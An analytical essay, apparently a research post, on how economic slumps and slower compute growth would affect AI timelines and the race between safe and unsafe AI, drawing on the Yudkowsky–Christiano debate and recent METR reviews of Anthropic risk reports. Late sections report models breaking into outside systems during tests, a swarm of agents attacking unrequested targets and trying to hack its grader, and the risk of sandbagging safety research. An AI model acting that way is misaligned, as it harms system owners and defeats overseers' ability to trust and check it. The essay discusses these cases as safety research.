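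In their model, AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. Both kinds of progress therefore slow down together, and:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

The constant c was close to 1 for OpenAI. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

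To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On average, ten times the computing power gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was fairly steady across model sizes, though it flattened slightly for the largest models.

They then took OpenAI's spending plans, in which the growth of computing power slows after about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, and AI that succeeds at week-long tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

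These delays are far longer than any a slump would cause just by shrinking the economy. If a slump takes two percentage points off the yearly tripling of computing power, a milestone five years away arrives about a month later. To cause a delay of years, a slump would have to stop investors from raising AI's share of the economy or slow the improvement of chips.

Even the delays from OpenAI's plans may be too long, because the model assumes that only computing power limits research, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing power still cut the growth of the time horizon by 45%, compared with 50% without them. But AI researchers could multiply much faster than human ones. METR also found that faster growth in training chips doesn't explain Anthropic's recent speed-up, which is a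 reason to doubt that progress depends so strictly on computing power. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had predicted that slower growth in computing power would have a milder effect, because companies would make up for some of the shortfall by investing more in algorithms.

### The explosion that didn't come in 2026

Slower population growth may already have cancelled one explosion. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

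population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

On this curve, population doubles each time the remaining years halve. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, and infinitely many on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years, but the idea behind the curve was serious. People can communicate and work together, so a larger human population might grow faster, whereas fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as it gets larger.

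*1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes this in terms of innovation. People invent better ways to grow food, the extra food supports more people, and more people invent more things. For most of history the world economy took less and less time to double, and the trend pointed to infinite growth early in the twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped falling. Families had begun to have fewer children than they could afford, so extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but "tractors can't invent things." AI might be able to, in which case money could again buy more researchers.

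If this is right, a change in family size that nobody intended as technology policy prevented an explosion, so a slump could also affect when one happens. If AI restored the loop in 2034, the explosion would coincidentally come only eight years after the date von Foerster predicted.

One problem with the story is that few national populations have ever grown by more than 4% a year through births alone, and the curve requires the whole world to grow that fast by about 2002. Population would have fallen below the curve soon afterwards even if families had stayed large. Smaller families made this happen sooner and prevented further acceleration, but an infinite population was never possible.

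The dates don't quite fit either. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that world population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, and according to *End of the world in 2026?* it fell behind only around 2000. The rate of population growth slowed after the 1960s, but if innovation depends on how many people there are, it should have kept accelerating until about 2000. Alexander's partial answer is that most inventions come from a few rich countries whose populations levelled off earlier. But in that case the curve for the whole world explains less than it seemed to.

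The curve's date is also less certain than its small margin of error suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with the explosion moved to about 2100 and the exponent changed to 1.17 still fits reasonably well. Falling fertility probably removed one source of accelerating growth, but it is much more doubtful that it cancelled anything like an intelligence explosion.

### Hanson's race

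Hanson hopes that machines will replace the missing people, but population decline may come before human-level AI and leave too little innovation to ever build it. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that if people don't find a solution before the economy shrinks, they probably never will.

A mild slump would delay advanced AI, but an endless decline in its inputs could prevent it. Under the delay formula, if those inputs shrink by 1% a year (g = −1%), AI arrives in 69 years when K is 50. When K is 100 or more, it never arrives, because all future inputs add up to only 100 years' worth at today's rate.

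Chip manufacturing could make the slowdown worse. Hanson points out that a shrinking economy loses economies of scale, and that people in it tend to patch up complicated systems instead of replacing them. A modern chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and its owner has to spread that cost over a huge number of chips. With fewer buyers each year, chipmakers might stop building new generations of factories well before they ran out of ideas for improving chips.

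The race looked closer when Hanson described it in 2023 than it does now. Even the earliest well-known estimate of the population peak, about 2056, is eleven years after the date by which Alexander thinks AGI is 75% likely. A study in *The Lancet* put the peak at 2064, according to *Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next*.

AI development could also continue after the population peaked. If the economy then halved every sixty years, as in Hanson's middle case, it would still supply, in total, about as many inputs as 87 years at the peak rate. At the slower decline in IIASA's central projection, it would supply about 230 years' worth. AI could also take a growing share of what remained. The decline would prevent human-level AI only if such AI were far harder to build than almost any forecaster in 2026 believes, or if governments held it back for many decades. Hanson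 worries about policies that slow AI because of the second possibility. A delay of ten years would probably leave plenty of time to finish, but a delay of a century might not.

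## The argument that slower growth gives friendly AI a better chance

If a slump delayed AI by ten years, the extra time would make AI safer only if the slump slowed safety research less than other AI research. It might not, since safety researchers also need salaries, computers and colleagues. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave two reasons to think a slump would slow work on friendly AI (FAI) less than other AI work.

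### Deep theory and brute force

Yudkowsky grew up believing in economic growth, and he still thought it was good for a world that would continue through steady technological progress. But he expected the future to depend on a race between friendly and unfriendly AI.

Yudkowsky's first reason was serial depth, the number of research steps that have to be done in sequence because each needs the result of the last. If a proof rests on twenty lemmas and each lemma uses the one before, a hundred mathematicians can't finish it much sooner than ten. Yudkowsky thought friendly AI would need a theory of how a machine could keep improving itself without its goals changing, and that the serial depth of this theory was the most likely reason for failure. People building unfriendly AI could more easily "cobble together lots of pieces". Different teams can make the pieces at the same time, so this work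 is more parallelizable, meaning that extra people or machines speed it up more.

His second reason was that unfriendly AI probably gains more from computing power than friendly AI does. More computation can often make up for poor understanding if a team only wants its system to work, but not if the team has to know why the system will stay safe.

Growth supplies both researchers and computing power, so on this view it speeds up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

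He also asked readers to compare worlds growing at 4% and 1% a year. Suppose AI's inputs grow as fast as the economy, and unfriendly AI would have arrived in 2035 at 4% growth. Under the delay formula, it would arrive in 2043 at 1% growth and in 2048 at zero growth. To delay it until 2055, the inputs would have to shrink by nearly 1% a year. So growth of 1% instead of 4% would alone have delayed unfriendly AI by about eight years, less than half of the twenty he wished for.

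Yudkowsky was asking whether a good person should seize or avoid chances to increase economic growth. He wasn't proposing that anyone try to slow the world economy, because he thought such attempts would probably achieve very little and many would be risky. He had ideas for speeding up growth, including a network of electric robotic cars, but was somewhat reluctant to promote anything that would leave everyone worse off if it succeeded. A reader called jmmcd suspected him of status quo bias and asked whether he would want people to seize chances to lower growth if it were two percentage points higher. The question is fair, because nothing in the argument makes today's growth rate special.

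Yudkowsky also warned against one-sided replies. A richer world would have more charitable money for friendly AI, more geniuses to work on it, and perhaps earlier technology for making people more intelligent. But it would also have more money and geniuses for AI in general, and the science that made people more intelligent would bring unfriendly AI closer. The same warning applies to his own side, which has to consider how a slump would hold back friendly AI as well as unfriendly AI.

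He half-jokingly considered investing on the assumption that stagnation would continue, because most of the worlds in which anyone survived would be stagnant. Some readers then suggested that the same reasoning might explain recent recessions, or Japan's two lost decades. Another reader, gjm, replied that it would equally well explain things that never happened, such as Alan Turing failing to publish his work on computation or Moore's Law ending in the early 1980s. If unfriendly AI had been killing off all the worlds with fast progress in computing, survivors should see much less of that progress in their history than we see in ours.

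### A race between two projects

Invented numbers make the argument easier to test. In this example, unfriendly AI takes 3,000 researcher-years of work that can be divided among any number of people, while friendly AI takes 25 years however many people work on it, because its steps must be done in sequence. If 100 researchers work on AI in general, unfriendly AI arrives in year 30, five years after friendly AI. If faster growth doubles their number to 200, unfriendly AI arrives in year 15, ten years before friendly AI. With 120 researchers, both arrive in year 25.

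As in the earlier example of research at half pace, slowing everything equally would not change whether friendly AI comes first. A reader called mwengler made this point under Yudkowsky's post, and added that Yudkowsky would have to slow down his own work too.

The researcher Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought he had the effect of growth backwards. If output per person rises without the population growing, the number of researchers need not increase. Each researcher gets more done, partly because technologies such as robotic cars save them time. Each also does more before retiring and being replaced by someone who has to learn the field from scratch. So growth speeds up work that has to be done in sequence and can't be divided among people.

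In the race, suppose growth makes everyone work 1.5 times as fast but leaves the number of AI researchers at 100. Unfriendly AI then arrives in year 20 and friendly AI in year 16.7, so friendly AI still wins. With N researchers working at s times the original speed, the dates are:

unfriendly AI: 3,000 / (N × s)

friendly AI: 25 / s

Both dates are divided by s, so speeding up or slowing down both projects equally can't change which one finishes first. Only N can change that, unless growth speeds up one project more than the other.

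| What growth does | Unfriendly AI | Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (100 researchers) | year 30 | year 25 |
| Doubles the number of AI researchers | year 15 | year 25 |
| Makes everyone 1.5 times as fast | year 20 | year 16.7 |
| Makes everyone 1.5 times as fast and raises AI researchers to 150 | year 13.3 | year 16.7 |
| Makes AI researchers 1.5 times as fast but safety theorists only 1.1 times | year 20 | year 22.7 |
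| Makes everyone 1.5 times as fast, while extra computing power replaces a fifth of the work on unfriendly AI | year 16 | year 16.7 |

Grace anticipated the case in which growth speeds up many activities but not people's ability to think. She thought this wasn't obviously true and would be a different argument from Yudkowsky's. The case is at least plausible, since faster computers help someone who runs experiments all day more than someone stuck on a proof. Grace's reply also doesn't address the case in the last row, which is Yudkowsky's second reason.

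Yudkowsky distinguished Moore's Law from ordinary economic growth, and was much surer that its partial breakdown was good news than that the slow economy was. A reader, jimrandomh, suspected that chip research was more serial than research on friendly AI, because chipmakers already had all the money they could use. If so, faster growth wouldn't bring better chips much sooner, though it would still let people buy more of them.

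The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sided with Grace. Yudkowsky had predicted that Christiano would disagree with her reply, and on hearing that Christiano found it a strong argument, he wondered whether they were "wildly at skew angles". Christiano explained that growth leaves about the same number of people working on AI at any time, but each does a larger share of the project, which should help work that depends on deep insight. He granted that a richer world might move some people into AI from other jobs, but he thought this effect was small.

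Whether a slump helps friendly AI therefore depends on its cause. If growth slows because ideas are getting harder to find, each researcher achieves less, so s falls. In this model, that delays both kinds of AI without changing which comes first. If growth slows because the population is shrinking, there may be fewer researchers, and that fall in N helps friendly AI. Grace's reply doesn't cover this kind of slump, since she assumed a roughly constant population. But AI companies have been hiring far faster than any population grows, so N might keep rising in AI even while the total number of researchers in the world falls.

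### How serial the work has to be

The race makes the extreme assumption that extra people do nothing at all for friendly AI. In Jones's idea production function, λ measures how much extra researchers add. In the race, λ is 1 for unfriendly AI and 0 for friendly AI. Suppose the true values are 3/4 and 1/2, and that growth doubles the number of people working on each. Unfriendly AI then arrives in year 17.8 instead of year 30, and friendly AI in year 17.7 instead of year 25, so friendly AI still wins by about two months. The doubling changes the winner only if friendly AI is so much more serial that its λ is lower by more than about 0.26.

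The reader owencb doubted that the difference was large, because institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks serial, and mathematicians have used them to explore new fields quite quickly. Another reader, Vaniver, suggested that people tend to see their own work as more serial than it is and other people's as more parallel. As a test, Vaniver proposed asking whether you would rather have two of yourself for six months or one of yourself for a year, answering for both your own field and someone else's, and then asking what makes the fields different. Yudkowsky worked on the theory of friendly AI and was mostly an outsider to building AI products, so this bias would have pushed him towards his conclusion.

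The need for secrecy also limited how many people could share the work. When a reader asked how to make friendly AI more parallelizable, Yudkowsky imagined a Manhattan Project with thousands of researchers, run by a government that understood the problem. Strict secrecy would let them divide the work without leaking results that helped others build unfriendly AI. He thought the project might not remove the serial depth, meaning the discoveries that have to be made in order, and he considered it politically impossible. But part of the disadvantage he saw for friendly AI evidently came from the danger of leaks rather than from serial depth.

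In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Philip Trammell discusses the loss that comes from dividing research among many minds. Writing and the internet reduced this loss, and AI could reduce it much further, because a company could run one mind four times the size instead of employing four people. If such minds did safety research, deep theory would be easier to speed up. They would also speed up AI research, so this weakens the argument only if the more serial work speeds up more.

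### Christiano's five claims

The discussion under Yudkowsky's post also contains a much broader objection from Christiano. He thought the argument needed five claims to be true at once:

1. Whether people get friendly or unfriendly AI matters more for future welfare than anything else.
2. This will happen quite soon, and relevant work on AI is already under way.
3. Which kind they get depends mainly on having the right theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
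4. Compared with work on unfriendly AI, the main difficulty in finding that theory is its serial depth.
5. A 1% boost to economic activity this year noticeably changes how parallel AI work is.

Christiano didn't see how anyone could defend giving any of these a probability above one half, and he put the chance that all five are true at under 1%. If the five claims were independent and each had a probability of one half, the chance that all are true would be about 3%, so he must have thought some of them much less likely than one half.

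He then estimated how much harm faster growth would do if they were all true. A lasting 1% increase in economic productivity might make the future 0.1% worse, and a single year of it might make the future 0.002% worse. He multiplied the one-year figure by a 1% chance that the story is right and got 0.00002%. He called this "ridiculously tiny" and expected almost any other effect of growth, such as a lower risk of war, to outweigh it.

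Yudkowsky replied that Christiano might be committing an "unpacking fallacy". You can make almost any event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps. A sceptic in 1960 could have listed a dozen things that had to go right for a Moon landing, given each a modest probability and concluded that it would never happen. Some steps would have proved unnecessary, the list would have left out other routes, and success at the early steps would have made the later ones more likely.

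He went through the list and gave his own odds. He thought claim 2 irrelevant, because even eighty years might not be enough for the serial work. He treated claims 3 and 4 as one claim, which he called the main weak point. He didn't multiply his odds, but they combine as follows:

| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky's odds | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50% | 5:1 to 10:1 | 83–91% |
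| 2 | at most 50% | not needed | – |
| 3 and 4 | at most 25%, if independent | 2:1 to 4:1 | 67–80% |
| 5 | at most 50% | 10:1 or better | 91% or more |
| All together | under 1% | – | roughly 50–66% |

Christiano denied that there was any fallacy. He argued that Yudkowsky had described one particular route by which growth could do harm, and that particular routes are usually unlikely. Even most events that happen were unlikely beforehand, such as a given lottery number winning.

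Chris Hallquist looked for psychological research that might settle the point. In one experiment, people judged death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" more probable than death from "natural causes", though the two mean the same thing. Listing the *ways* something could happen made it seem more likely. Hallquist recognized that this doesn't support Yudkowsky's complaint, which was about listing the *steps* something requires. Nick Beckstead added that such results show that people are inconsistent, but not which way of asking gives the better answer.

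Yudkowsky has a point about claims 3 and 4. Someone who thinks that safe AI requires a deep theory will probably also think that the theory requires many steps in sequence. If claim 3 has a probability of one half, and claim 4 has a probability of 80% once claim 3 is true, the probability of both is 40%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying one half by one half. But that is only a 1.6-fold difference, while the two men's final figures differ at least fiftyfold, so most of their dispute is about AI rather than how to combine the probabilities.

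Claims 3 and 4 contribute most to the gap. Yudkowsky's odds for the pair are about three times Christiano's upper limit, whereas each of the other claims accounts for a factor of two or less. The arguments about claims 3 and 4 also show how weak the case for serial depth was. Christiano listed other possibilities, such as two approaches to AI, one of which happens to be safe, or many approaches among which people have to choose wisely. In most such cases, adding people to work in parallel does no harm, and in some it helps. He compared AI to a dam. If safety depends on understanding the dam before building it, nobody would worry that hiring more engineers would let one of them stumble on a way to build it without understanding it.

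The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody can build a working dam by accident, and Yudkowsky feared that people could build a working AI without understanding it. But his conclusion also depends on the missing theory being hard to divide among many researchers. He offered little support for this beyond his impression that the problems were "insight-heavy", so Christiano has the stronger argument on this point.

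Yudkowsky has the stronger case on claim 1. Christiano objected that future people will also build nanotechnology, and nobody thinks the kind they build will settle the value of the future. But there is good reason to treat AI differently, because very capable AI could pursue goals of its own and nanotechnology by itself can't. An older disagreement underlies this claim, about whether one AI project will suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected that one would, and that everything would depend on how well its makers had solved the problem by then. Christiano thought such a lead improbable. When Yudkowsky asked whether their whole dispute came down to this, Christiano answered that education and good public debate would help even if one project did pull ahead.

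Christiano had the better argument on claim 2 in 2013. He asked whether the main effect of economic progress in 1600 or 1800 had been on how parallel AI research was. It clearly hadn't, and growth matters more for other reasons the further away AI is. Events since then have largely made claim 2 true, but the delay from a slump shrinks as AI gets closer, which limits how much this helps Yudkowsky's case.

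On claim 5, Yudkowsky argued that if AI settles the long-run future, today's growth affects that future only through AI, so we need to know only whether the effect is good or bad, not how large it is. He thought it very likely that a wealthier planet would have more AI researchers. Christiano thought few people would change jobs, and he is surely right about a 1% boost in one year. Yudkowsky has a better case over decades, because the share of people working in research rose as rich countries got richer. But this doesn't show that growth was the cause. As a reader called elharo noted, new technology may lead to growth more than the reverse.

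The effect is also "ridiculously tiny" partly because Christiano considered such a small boost. If growth falls from 3% to 1% for fifty years, the economy is on average about 36% smaller over that period than it would have been. If the effect grows in proportion, his figure of 0.1% for each 1% means that such a slump would make the future 3.6% better if the story is true. Multiplied by his 1% odds that it is true, that comes to about 0.04%. At Yudkowsky's odds, it comes to around 2%, which is an enormous benefit if the whole future of humanity is at stake. These very rough numbers assume that a slump slows AI about as much as everything else, and recent spending on AI is a good reason to doubt that.

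### What growth speeds up

Christiano also made a positive case for growth. Speeding up everything equally would make no difference, he argued, so the effect of growth depends on what it doesn't speed up. Growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, from manufacturing and education to philosophy and government. It speeds up accidents and conflicts less, and doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters at all. People in a faster-growing world therefore reach any given technology after fewer wars, and they have learned more by then, because they can fit more education into a life of the same length.

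Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how this would make AI go better. Christiano didn't think sensible people reason about the future through detailed stories, but he reluctantly offered a few. Someone might have to decide whether to run an AI or wait, and correctly choose to wait. Researchers might hear an argument that one line of work is safer than another, and be more likely to respond if the argument is right. Yudkowsky replied that people will face such decisions at a certain level of scientific development, and that faster growth brings them to that level sooner, with less time to think beforehand.

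He also suggested a clearer way to put the question. If the world had completed the economic development of 1913 to 2013 by 2003, would it have been better or worse prepared for AI at that point than it was in 2013? On Christiano's view it would have been better prepared, because it would have gone through about ten fewer years of wars and accidents. On Yudkowsky's view it would have been worse prepared, because people would have had ten fewer years to think. Grace would answer that people in the faster world would have got more thinking done each year. So they disagree more about whether the most important kind of thinking keeps pace with growth than about growth in general.

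Christiano's rule is that growth speeds up what people are trying to do, which he said is good as long as they are trying to do good things. Very capable AI is an exception, because people are trying hard to build it, and if it turns out unfriendly, the disaster will come from something they were aiming at. The rule is a good reason to expect growth to improve schools and hospitals, but it doesn't show that AI will become safer as fast as it becomes more capable.

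Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, rejected the common argument that, because progress has made life better so far, adding to it must be very valuable in the very long run. Progress will eventually reach a limit, and most of history may come afterwards, so getting there a little earlier adds little. His case for growth therefore depends on the unequal speeds, as does the value of extra time for AI safety.

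The debate made Yudkowsky question his conclusion, though he didn't give it up. He thought the most promising counterargument was that growth has many good effects, which together might outweigh its effect on the race.

### Wei Dai's version

The computer engineer Wei Dai reached the same conclusion without relying on serial depth. He thought that friendly AI was harder to build and that people were putting much less effort into it. Years later, a reader commenting on *Existential risk and economic growth* treated his argument as separate from Yudkowsky's. It is separate, because it would still work if both kinds of research were equally easy to share.

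Dai illustrated the argument with made-up numbers. Unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while friendly AI takes 2,000 and gets 1. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, unfriendly AI arrives in about 36 years. Friendly AI is only 5% finished by then in either case, so slow growth alone doesn't let it arrive first. Slow growth does leave more time in which something else might change the odds, such as a large shift of effort towards safety.

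If the chance of such a change is 1% a year, the chance that it happens within 100 years is 63%, but within 36 years it is only 30%. The yearly chance in the fast-growing world would have to be almost three times as high to reach 63% in 36 years. Dai accepted that growth might raise the yearly chance, but he doubted that it would raise it enough.

The difference is smaller for the slump in the opening question. With Dai's other numbers, unfriendly AI takes 46 years if the economy grows by 3% a year and 69 years if it grows by 1%. The chance that a change comes in time rises from 37% to 50%. If AI needs only ten years' worth of inputs at today's rate, instead of a hundred, the chance rises from 8.4% to 9.1%. Dai's argument is therefore much stronger for someone who thinks AI is several decades away.

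Yudkowsky added that the change would most likely come from the movement of people trying to reason carefully about how to do the most good, and that this movement was growing faster than the economy. owencb thought this was the best single argument that growth might be bad at present. But the argument depends on how much a slump would slow the movement.

If effort on friendly AI starts at Dai's 1 unit a year and grows by 10% a year whatever the economy does, friendly AI takes 53 years. At 3% economic growth, unfriendly AI takes 46 years and arrives first. At 1%, friendly AI arrives first by 16 years. But if the slump also cuts the growth of safety work from 10% to 7%, friendly AI takes 71 years and arrives a little over a year after unfriendly AI. owencb guessed that a slump would slow the movement, though less than proportionally. A proportional slowdown would cut the movement's growth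 to 3.3% in this example, so his guess allows any rate between 3.3% and 10%, and either kind of AI could arrive first.

owencb also saw a reason why safety work might do better in a rich world. Building AI pays off quickly, so people do it even when money is short. Safety research is more of a luxury, and prosperous societies can afford more luxuries. In that case a slump would hit safety research harder than AI research, and premise 3 of the extra-time argument would be false. Dai himself, after reading the debate, said that he should perhaps be less certain of his conclusion.

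### Whether to oppose pro-growth policy

Yudkowsky had stopped short of recommending that anyone work against growth. In 2022, *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?* asked whether people worried about AI should oppose pro-growth policies such as high-skill immigration, cheaper housing and cheap energy. The "valley" is the idea that slightly wiser government could make the world more dangerous, by speeding up AI, before much wiser government made it safer.

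The argument is that pro-growth policies bring advanced AI sooner, and that having less time to make AI safe raises the risk by more than faster safety research lowers it. On this view, the risk from AI outweighs everything else, so people who worry about AI shouldn't support these policies and perhaps should oppose them. The author found the conclusion "very distasteful" but thought the counterarguments underwhelming.

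Yudkowsky, Grace and Christiano had argued about the second step nine years earlier, and the essay assumes it without giving a new reason. The author raises the possible objection that a society competent enough to get growth right may also be competent enough to handle AI. Gathering more clever people in technology hubs might also help safety research enough to outweigh the danger. The author finds this more believable for housing and immigration than for energy, because cheap energy mostly helps people who run very large experiments.

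The race model gives some reason to treat the policies separately. In the model, immigration matters only if it increases N, the number of people in the world who work on AI. An engineer who would otherwise have worked in a bank adds to N, but one who moves from a laboratory in Toronto to one in San Francisco does not, though she may work faster. If Yudkowsky's second reason is right, cheap energy has the most one-sided effect of the policies, because it adds computing power, which favours unfriendly AI. But electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so the effect might be small.

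One reader of the essay thought the valley might well exist but shouldn't change anyone's decisions, because the people who worry about AI aren't the ones building it and can't stop those who are. This overlooks voters. In the 2013 discussion, an anonymous reader had pointed out that voters sometimes have to choose between a candidate who favours growth and one who doesn't, when no candidate offers exactly what they want for AI. A voter who accepts the argument for slower growth has a reason to prefer the second candidate. But it is a weak reason, because it's so unclear whether slower growth would help or hurt, and the ordinary benefits of housing and immigration are far more certain.

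Someone who wants more time for safety research could also try to slow AI directly. Yudkowsky noted that putting fewer resources into AI would slow unfriendly AI without slowing the whole economy, though he warned that finance firms and companies like Google did a lot of the research. Matthew Barnett disputes that AI can be separated from the wider economy. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, he argues that stopping AI would shut off the source of nearly all growth, and compares it to pausing electricity in 1880. If AI does come to drive most growth, holding it back will do about as much economic damage as a general slump. Until then, limiting AI would gain time with much less economic loss than slowing growth in everything.

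## Whether safety research would gain from the extra time

In 2013 Yudkowsky thought of friendly and unfriendly AI as two projects with different methods. Today the same companies work on both, using the same models. A company trains a large model to predict text, then trains it further to be useful and behave well. If this works, the AI is safe, but if it goes wrong in a way that nobody notices, the same people will have built an unsafe AI on the same chips with nearly the same code.

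A slump therefore can't slow unsafe AI without also slowing safe AI. It could still help if it gave safety researchers longer to study each generation of models before companies built the next one.

### Why alignment research needs new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive of Anthropic argues that calling for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the extra time had no clear use. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can test whether a method for catching a deceptive model works. Amodei thinks one or two extra years of alignment research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

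This view suits him, since he spent those years building the models. It also leaves out work that could have started without the models, such as drafting laws. But he is right that many safety methods can't be tested properly on models too weak to need them.

Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months, and researchers need nine months to understand a generation well enough to make it safe. After three years, companies have built six generations and researchers understand four. If a slump lengthens the time between generations to nine months without slowing the researchers, they keep up. If it also slows the researchers, so that they need thirteen and a half months per generation, they still understand only four generations when the sixth arrives.

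A much longer gap between model generations would help safety research less than it seems. If new models came every two years, researchers would finish studying each generation after nine months and have to spend the other fifteen on work that didn't need new models.

### Work that can continue without them

Some philosophical problems may take far more than fifteen months to solve. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, thinks that even if AI never tries to take over, people probably won't be able to solve all the problems it will bring without a pause of perhaps several decades. We may need to understand consciousness to treat AI systems well, and we may need to understand how philosophy makes progress to protect people from extremely persuasive AI. This is the kind of serial work Yudkowsky had in mind, and it could continue in almost any slump because it needs little money or computing power.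 But philosophers have worked on consciousness for centuries, and another decade might not be enough. Dai also fears that the economics of advanced AI may naturally concentrate power in a few hands, which a pause wouldn't necessarily change.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, must partly be done in sequence because each method builds on earlier ones. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared its goal to a very precise MRI scan of a model, and wrote that AI as a whole was further ahead and advancing very quickly. Researchers still don't fully understand the models they have, so they could make progress for years without new ones. But they need computers, and a method that works on today's models might fail on later ones.

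Making laws and building institutions are the clearest examples of work that has to be done in sequence. Legislators have to pass a law before an agency can hire inspectors, and the inspectors have to visit some laboratories before anyone knows whether the law works. Doubling the number of legislators wouldn't speed this up. In an essay from June 2026, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Extra years would help here even without new inventions.

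The extra time might help less if AI itself had stalled, because governments often act only once a problem is visible. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) expects that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. A stall would postpone that change, and voters who had heard for ten years that dangerous AI was coming might reasonably stop paying attention.

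### Research done by AI

AI systems can now do some safety research. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views, considers this very important because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. He adds that even if AI systems did most or all of the work, they would still need enough time to do it.

If AI will do the safety research, a slump that delays AI also delays the systems that would do that work. This only partly undermines the argument that a slump gives safety research more time, because the slump delays dangerous AI too, and existing research can continue at its old pace in the meantime. The slump does harm only if AI progress later resumes so quickly that the new AI assistants have little time to work on safety before dangerous models arrive.

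It is also uncertain how much safety research AI can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one large-scale example. To find out how often its models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, the company scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. Its model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records the scan flagged. A person spending ten minutes on each would need more than 700 working years. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

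An earlier search by an AI agent had missed the records that contained one of the four. A review of records is also much easier to check than a new theory of alignment, since people can look at a sample and see whether the model got it right. The gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe between checkable and open-ended tasks matters a great deal here, because alignment research includes both.

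A misaligned assistant might also do safety research badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers this danger and includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it is poor evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

### Whether safety work is keeping up

If safety research were already keeping pace with AI, extra time would add little. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to AI's risks, but he gives no figure. Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, is both safety work and product development, so a company can count it as either.

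METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more informative. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

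Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and weren't sure its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

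The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed it, though Jurkovic and colleagues say they made no redactions and changed none of their conclusions.

If they are right, the models were safe largely because they were weak, and that kind of safety disappears as models improve. In November, after METR got much more access, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for risks from automated research.

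In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over much of the internet.

All this is good evidence that safety researchers need more time, but weaker evidence that they would succeed if they had it. It doesn't show that a slump would give them that time.

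### Five kinds of slowdown

Much depends on what slows down. The table gives the most likely effects of five kinds of slowdown while AI is still advancing.

| What slows | Effect on AI progress | Effect on safety research | What might build up unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole economy | Small while AI takes a growing share of spending | Donors and governments have less to give | Very little |
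| Chips | Large | Big experiments suffer, but theory and law continue | Ideas that need more computing power |
| AI funding | Large once existing data centres are full | Companies may cut teams that earn no money | Idle chips, for a few years |
| The number of researchers | Small at first, because AI companies hire from other fields | Experienced people become harder to find | Computing power waiting for better ideas |
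| AI, by deliberate agreement | As large as the rules make it | Rules can exempt it and governments can fund it | Chips or ideas, if the rules don't cover them |

An economy-wide slump would probably help safety research least during a boom in AI spending. AI companies would keep raising money, but safety researchers at universities and charities would have to compete for shrinking budgets. If safety research is a luxury, as owencb suggested in 2013, the slump could slow it more than it slowed AI.

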